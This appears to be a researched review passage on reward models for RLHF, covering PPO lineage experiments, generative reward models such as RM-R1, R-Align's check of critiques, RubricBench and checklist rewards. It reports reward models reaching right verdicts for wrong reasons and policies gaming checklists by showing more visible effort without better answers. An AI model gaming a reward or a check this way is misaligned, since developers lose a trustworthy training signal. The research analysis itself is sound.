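Other experiments suggest that a shared lineage isn't always necessary. In the Berkeley study, a reward model built on InternLM2 improved a Llama policy by 26 points in human votes, although the study used DPO, with only the ranking of the answers. After rescaling every reward model's scores, Razin and colleagues found that a reward model built on Gemma 2 raised the ArmoRM scores of both Pythia and Llama policies.

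The PPO experiment also tested only a narrow range of lineages, since all 17 reward models descend from the same pretrained Llama model. A "different" lineage here means different training after pretraining. The researchers used only reward models with the same tokenizer as Tülu 3 8B SFT, because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the policy split text into different tokens. This excluded their Qwen-based reward models. A reward model built on another company's pretrained model might do worse still, or the problem might be specific to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

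Every training run started from the same policy, and nobody voted on the finished policies' answers. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from training across a variety of settings. A careful developer would choose a policy this way, but it hides over-optimization that sets in later. Two reward models with equally good best checkpoints could differ in how soon the policy starts to get worse.

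### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to picking a finished reward model for best-of-N sampling. For PPO and similar methods, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a leading model instead of its weights. A developer would train a reward model from their own policy's SFT model, using the leading model's preference data and similar settings. VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* quotes the same advice for companies, which is to download a top model for use at inference time but adopt the leaders' data and methods for RLHF.

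A developer training Tülu 3 8B SFT who downloaded the highest-scoring Llama-based reward model would get a policy that scores 54.5. Using the same recipe to train a reward model from Tülu 3 8B SFT would give a lower benchmark score but a policy that scores 60.4. DPO on the Tülu preference data reaches 60.3 without a reward model, so the extra work gains only 0.1 points on these nine tests.

Copying a recipe also requires access to the data, so developers can do this with the first Skywork-Reward models but not with Skywork-Reward-V2.

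## Generative reward models: right verdicts for wrong reasons

AI2's reward models, like most of those described so far, score each answer without explaining the score. When a policy trained on the scores turns out badly, researchers need further tests to find out why. A generative reward model is a language model that keeps its ability to write. It reads a prompt and usually two answers, writes criteria and a critique, and then names the better answer. Developers hoped that reasoning first would make the verdicts more accurate. The written reasoning also lets researchers check whether the stated reasons are sound.

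### How RM-R1 reaches a verdict

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of generative reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, built mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Given a request and two answers, an RM-R1 model first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For a chat request, it writes weighted criteria for a good answer and uses them to compare the two answers. For a request that needs mathematics, programming or several steps of reasoning, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution.

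The researchers trained one version from Qwen 2.5's instruction-tuned models in two steps:

1. They gave stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 8,700 preference pairs with the correct verdicts and had them write judgments that supported those verdicts. Qwen then learned to imitate the judgments.
2. They used reinforcement learning (GRPO) on preference pairs, mostly from Skywork's cleaned data. A judgment earned 1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

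The reward in the second step does not depend on the criteria or the critique, so two judgments that name the right answer receive the same reward even if one has sound reasons and the other has poor ones.

This table compares the two largest RM-R1 models with the best score-only model in the paper. RMB is another public benchmark of preference data.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
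|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B (score only) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a Qwen model already trained to reason | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, trained to give only the verdict | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |

The best RM-R1 model leads INF-ORM-70B by 2.7 points on average across three benchmarks, but the whole lead comes from RM-Bench, and it did slightly worse on the other two. It got 91.8 percent of RM-Bench's mathematics comparisons right, where the previous best was 73 percent. Solving a problem before judging the answers is an obvious advantage in mathematics.

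The last two rows are a fairer test of reasoning, because both models started from the same base and used the same preference data. Reasoning added 3.8 points. Skywork-Reward-V2 came out after RM-R1, and later papers still compared generative models with Skywork's 2024 models, so it isn't clear that generative reward models are more accurate than the best score-only ones. They are slower, since they write a judgment for every comparison, and RM-R1's accuracy improved as the researchers raised the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

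One of the paper's own examples shows why the reasons need checking. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other explains seven. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight and correctly chose the second answer, partly because it wrongly considered "vision loss", which was on the list, untypical of the disease. Eye damage is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease.

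### Two possible verdicts make luck common

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that compared two answers to a prompt often picked the right one but gave a flawed critique. They almost never reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, because a mathematics problem has so many possible wrong answers.

Suppose a reward model has a sound reason for its verdict on half of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 75 percent of the time, and a third of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. Another model could have the same accuracy but a sound reason for every right verdict, so researchers can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone.

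### How R-Align checks the reasons

*R-Align*, which Yanlin Lai, Mitt Huang and colleagues published in February 2026, measures how often generative reward models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The researchers work at Tsinghua University, the Chinese company StepFun and the University of Science and Technology of China. In their opening example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model picks a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list, so in training it would reward a policy for adding bullets.

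To check the reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference rationale for every pair. HelpSteer3, the successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer2, includes comments from several annotators on each pair, and Gemini merged these into one explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes have only labels, so Gemini wrote its own explanation of why the preferred answer might be better.

Gemini 3 Pro then served as the checker. It picked out the decisive points in the reference rationale, such as a factual error in one answer, and looked for them in the reward model's critique. A critique failed if it missed the decisive points or made only a vague claim, such as that one answer was more detailed. The F-Score counts an item only if the verdict is right and the critique passes:

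F-Score = verdict accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail)

The two reward models mentioned earlier show the difference. RRM-32B, a specialized reward model, chose the right answer on 74.7 percent of HelpSteer3 items, and Qwen3-14B, an ordinary chat model, did so on 74.1 percent. But 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had failing reasons, compared with 40 percent of Qwen3-14B's, so their F-Scores were 30.6 and 44.5. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

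On HelpSteer3, the reasons also failed for 32.9 percent of the correct verdicts from the RM-R1 version built on Qwen 2.5 Instruct and 50.7 percent of those from the version built on a reasoning model. The second version had the slightly higher benchmark average in the earlier table.

The check can fail a critique for giving a good reason that the reference rationale left out. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rate of the models tested on HelpSteer3, 5.6 percent, but it also wrote the references and marked the critiques. To validate the checker, the researchers had people mark 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques. Gemini agreed with them closely (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but this is a small sample from one model.

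### The correlation rests on seven reward models

The researchers then trained two reward models from each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They rewarded one for correct verdicts alone, as in RM-R1's second step, and the other only when its verdict was correct and its critique passed a check by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs less to run than Gemini.

They used PPO to train a policy from Qwen3-8B with each reward model. Because these reward models only compare two answers, the researchers had another model write a reference answer to each prompt in advance. The policy earned 1 if the reward model preferred its answer to the reference, and −1 if it didn't or if the answer was much longer than the reference. The variance of this reward is 1 when the policy wins half the time but only 0.19 when it wins 95 percent of the time, so the choice of reference answers affects how fast the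 policy learns.

The first three columns of figures are percentages on HelpSteer3. The last column is the policy's average score on eight tests, on which the starting policy averaged 53.9.

| Reward model | Verdict accuracy | Correct verdicts with failing reasons | F-Score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
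| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |

Verdict accuracy correlated with the policies' averages at 0.37, and the F-Score at 0.95. The researchers show the last policy's result only in graphs, but an average of about 54.8 reproduces both correlations (author's calculation). Both figures therefore appear to be computed from these seven reward models.

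Seven reward models are too few to establish the difference between the two correlations. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.88 for verdict accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-Score. Much of the gap comes from RRM-32B, and without it the correlations are 0.81 and 0.90 (author's calculations). The collapsed policy is important evidence, because a developer who relied on verdict accuracy would have had no warning of it, but the other six reward models give little reason to prefer one measure over the other.

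No people judged the policies. Five of the eight tests cover competition mathematics, science, programming and precise instructions. The other three, WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge, test general chat and normally use a language model as the judge. The best policy gained 12.8 to 33.7 points on each of these three and lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on each of the other five. The experiment shows that reward models with a high F-Score, which a language model calculates, produce policies that language models rate highly. People might rate them highly too, but the researchers didn't test this.

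### Training on verdicts can make the reasons worse

In the table, rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts raised its accuracy by 1.4 points but made its reasons fail more often. The 8B model's reasons hardly changed on the same benchmark. Two other groups, both using references based on human writing, also found that the reasons got worse.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate points. They asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and list five reasons each, then measured what share of the annotators' points each model found. Some of the researchers are on the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models.

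In one example, a user wants adverts for a product called "Tips", each under 100 characters. Both o3 and the smaller o3-mini picked the answer that people preferred. The annotator had made four points, including that the other answer exceeded the limit and never named the product. o3 found three of these points, while o3-mini found none and praised the preferred answer for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the adverts were under 100 characters.

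Even the best models recovered only about 40 percent of the human points. This measure counts every point an annotator made, while *R-Align* requires only the decisive ones, so the results here seem much worse than those in *R-Align*, where GPT-5's reasons failed for only 11.7 percent of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts when it reasoned first. Researchers can use either measure to rank reward models, but not to determine the true share of bad judgments.

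Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that safety researchers normally use for a model that hides its real aims. The reward models in these experiments learn whatever earns the reward, and nothing suggests that they hide anything. When the researchers trained a reward model on verdicts alone, the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparison rose from 18 to 62 percent, and the share of human points it recovered fell from 25 to 21 percent. When they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, the share of human points recovered rose to 37 percent.

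They then used each reward model to train a Qwen policy and tested the results on Arena-Hard v2. The reward model trained on reasons led to a better score in creative writing, 69.1 against 62.0. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping error bars.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, whose RM-Bench score appeared earlier, supervise each part of their reward model's judgment. The model writes several criteria, says which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. A model trained only on overall verdicts can pick a winner first and then rate that answer better on every criterion. To prevent this, the researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model that is given the two answers and a single criterion, but not the overall verdict, so it can't copy that verdict. The reward model gets a higher reward when its decision on each criterion matches the separate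 model's. The researchers also used reference criteria during training to guide which criteria the reward model writes.

The table shows results on HelpSteer3, in percent. A larger language model compared the judgments with references based on human comments.

| Training | Overall verdict | Decisions on single criteria | Match with human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 58.6 | 30.2 |
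| Then rewarded for verdicts | 74.9 | 54.3 | 27.4 |
| Full method | 76.7 | 65.8 | 35.3 |
| Full method without the single-criterion checks | 75.6 | 56.5 | 32.5 |
| Full method without the reference criteria | 76.2 | 63.4 | 28.8 |

Training on verdicts alone again improved the verdicts but worsened the reasoning behind them. The last two rows show that adding single-criterion checks mainly improves the decisions, while adding reference criteria mainly improves the choice of criteria.

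The researchers also used DPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with several reward models, and averaged the results from two chat benchmarks. Their 8B reward model gave an average of 48.8, compared with 47.1 for a Skywork model that outputs only a score and 40.3 for the starting policy. Their 4B reward model gave 46.9, slightly below Skywork's. They didn't train a policy with the version rewarded only for verdicts, so we can't tell from this test how much the better reasoning contributed.

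### Criteria written by models and by people

A reward model can follow its criteria faithfully and still fail if the criteria are wrong. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,147 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, PPE, RewardBench 2 and similar sources. The researchers, mainly at City University of Hong Kong and Tencent, chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers.

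They then had the same language models judge the pairs with no criteria, with criteria that a model wrote, and with the human criteria. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Judge | No criteria | Model-written criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

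Human-written criteria improved accuracy by 22 to 28 points over model-written ones. More computation didn't close the gap. Sampling 32 sets of criteria instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0 to 46.8 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was 75.4 percent accurate with only two human-written criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0 percent with a full set of model-written ones.

Models often wrote criteria as if every request deserved a direct answer. One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so they favour an answer based on an invented rate of 3 percent. Model-written criteria also seldom required a refusal on safety prompts, so they gave accuracies of 25 to 39 percent there, compared with at least 89 percent for human criteria.

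The researchers deliberately kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, which is partly why these accuracies are low and why some models score below 50 percent. RM-R1 scored 44.6 percent and ArmoRM 50.3, but both could still beat chance on ordinary pairs. The researchers also selected some items because language models had reasoned badly about them, so the gap between human and model-written criteria may be smaller on ordinary pairs. The researchers didn't train policies, so the effect of better criteria on a policy is unknown.

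Better criteria wouldn't eliminate every error either, since the judges still got at least 15 percent of the pairs wrong with human criteria. In some cases, a judge identified that an answer broke an essential requirement but still chose it because it was better explained.

### Programs and checklists as rewards

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of reward now used in post-training: human preferences, programs that check answers, and rubrics, which are checklists that a language model applies. Program-checked rewards are most common in mathematics and coding. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls training with them "widely adopted".

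The *R-Align* experiments give one reason to check answers with a program where that works. Training on chat prompts with the 8B reward model that was trained only on verdicts lowered the policy's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 67.6 to 58.3. But developers may also want to reward style, consistency or shorter reasoning, which a program that checks the final answer doesn't measure. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi on this point.

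For open-ended requests, checklists are the main alternative to reward models that judge an answer as a whole. A language model marks the answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the marks into one reward. The marks still depend on the model's judgment, and developers sometimes train a model specifically for this task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative reward model that learns to apply a given checklist. Several stronger models mark each answer, and the reward model gets a higher reward when its marks match their median on each criterion. This training is stricter than rewarding only the overall verdict, but it doesn't reward the model's written reasoning, so the model can still give a correct mark for a bad reason.

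Policies can also exploit checklists. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports that checklist scores favour visible effort, such as re-checking a step, so a policy can raise its score by showing more of it without improving the answer. It also notes that no public dataset pairs problem-specific checklists with reasoning data at the scale reinforcement learning needs. A model could easily write the checklists, but RubricBench shows how much model-written criteria can miss.

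The DPO experiment by Chen, Zhao and colleagues includes RLCF, a checklist method whose developers had argued that checklists are better than reward models. The policy trained with RLCF averaged 42.6 on two general-chat benchmarks, well below the one trained with Skywork's score-only reward model. Checklists may do better on prompts with many explicit requirements.

Companies that build open models are still trying to improve learned reward models. Employees of Alibaba, StepFun and Tencent co-wrote several of the 2026 papers described here, and *R-Align* calls RLHF "indispensable" for tasks where no program can check the answer. This evidence doesn't show how much learned reward models contributed to the companies' released models.
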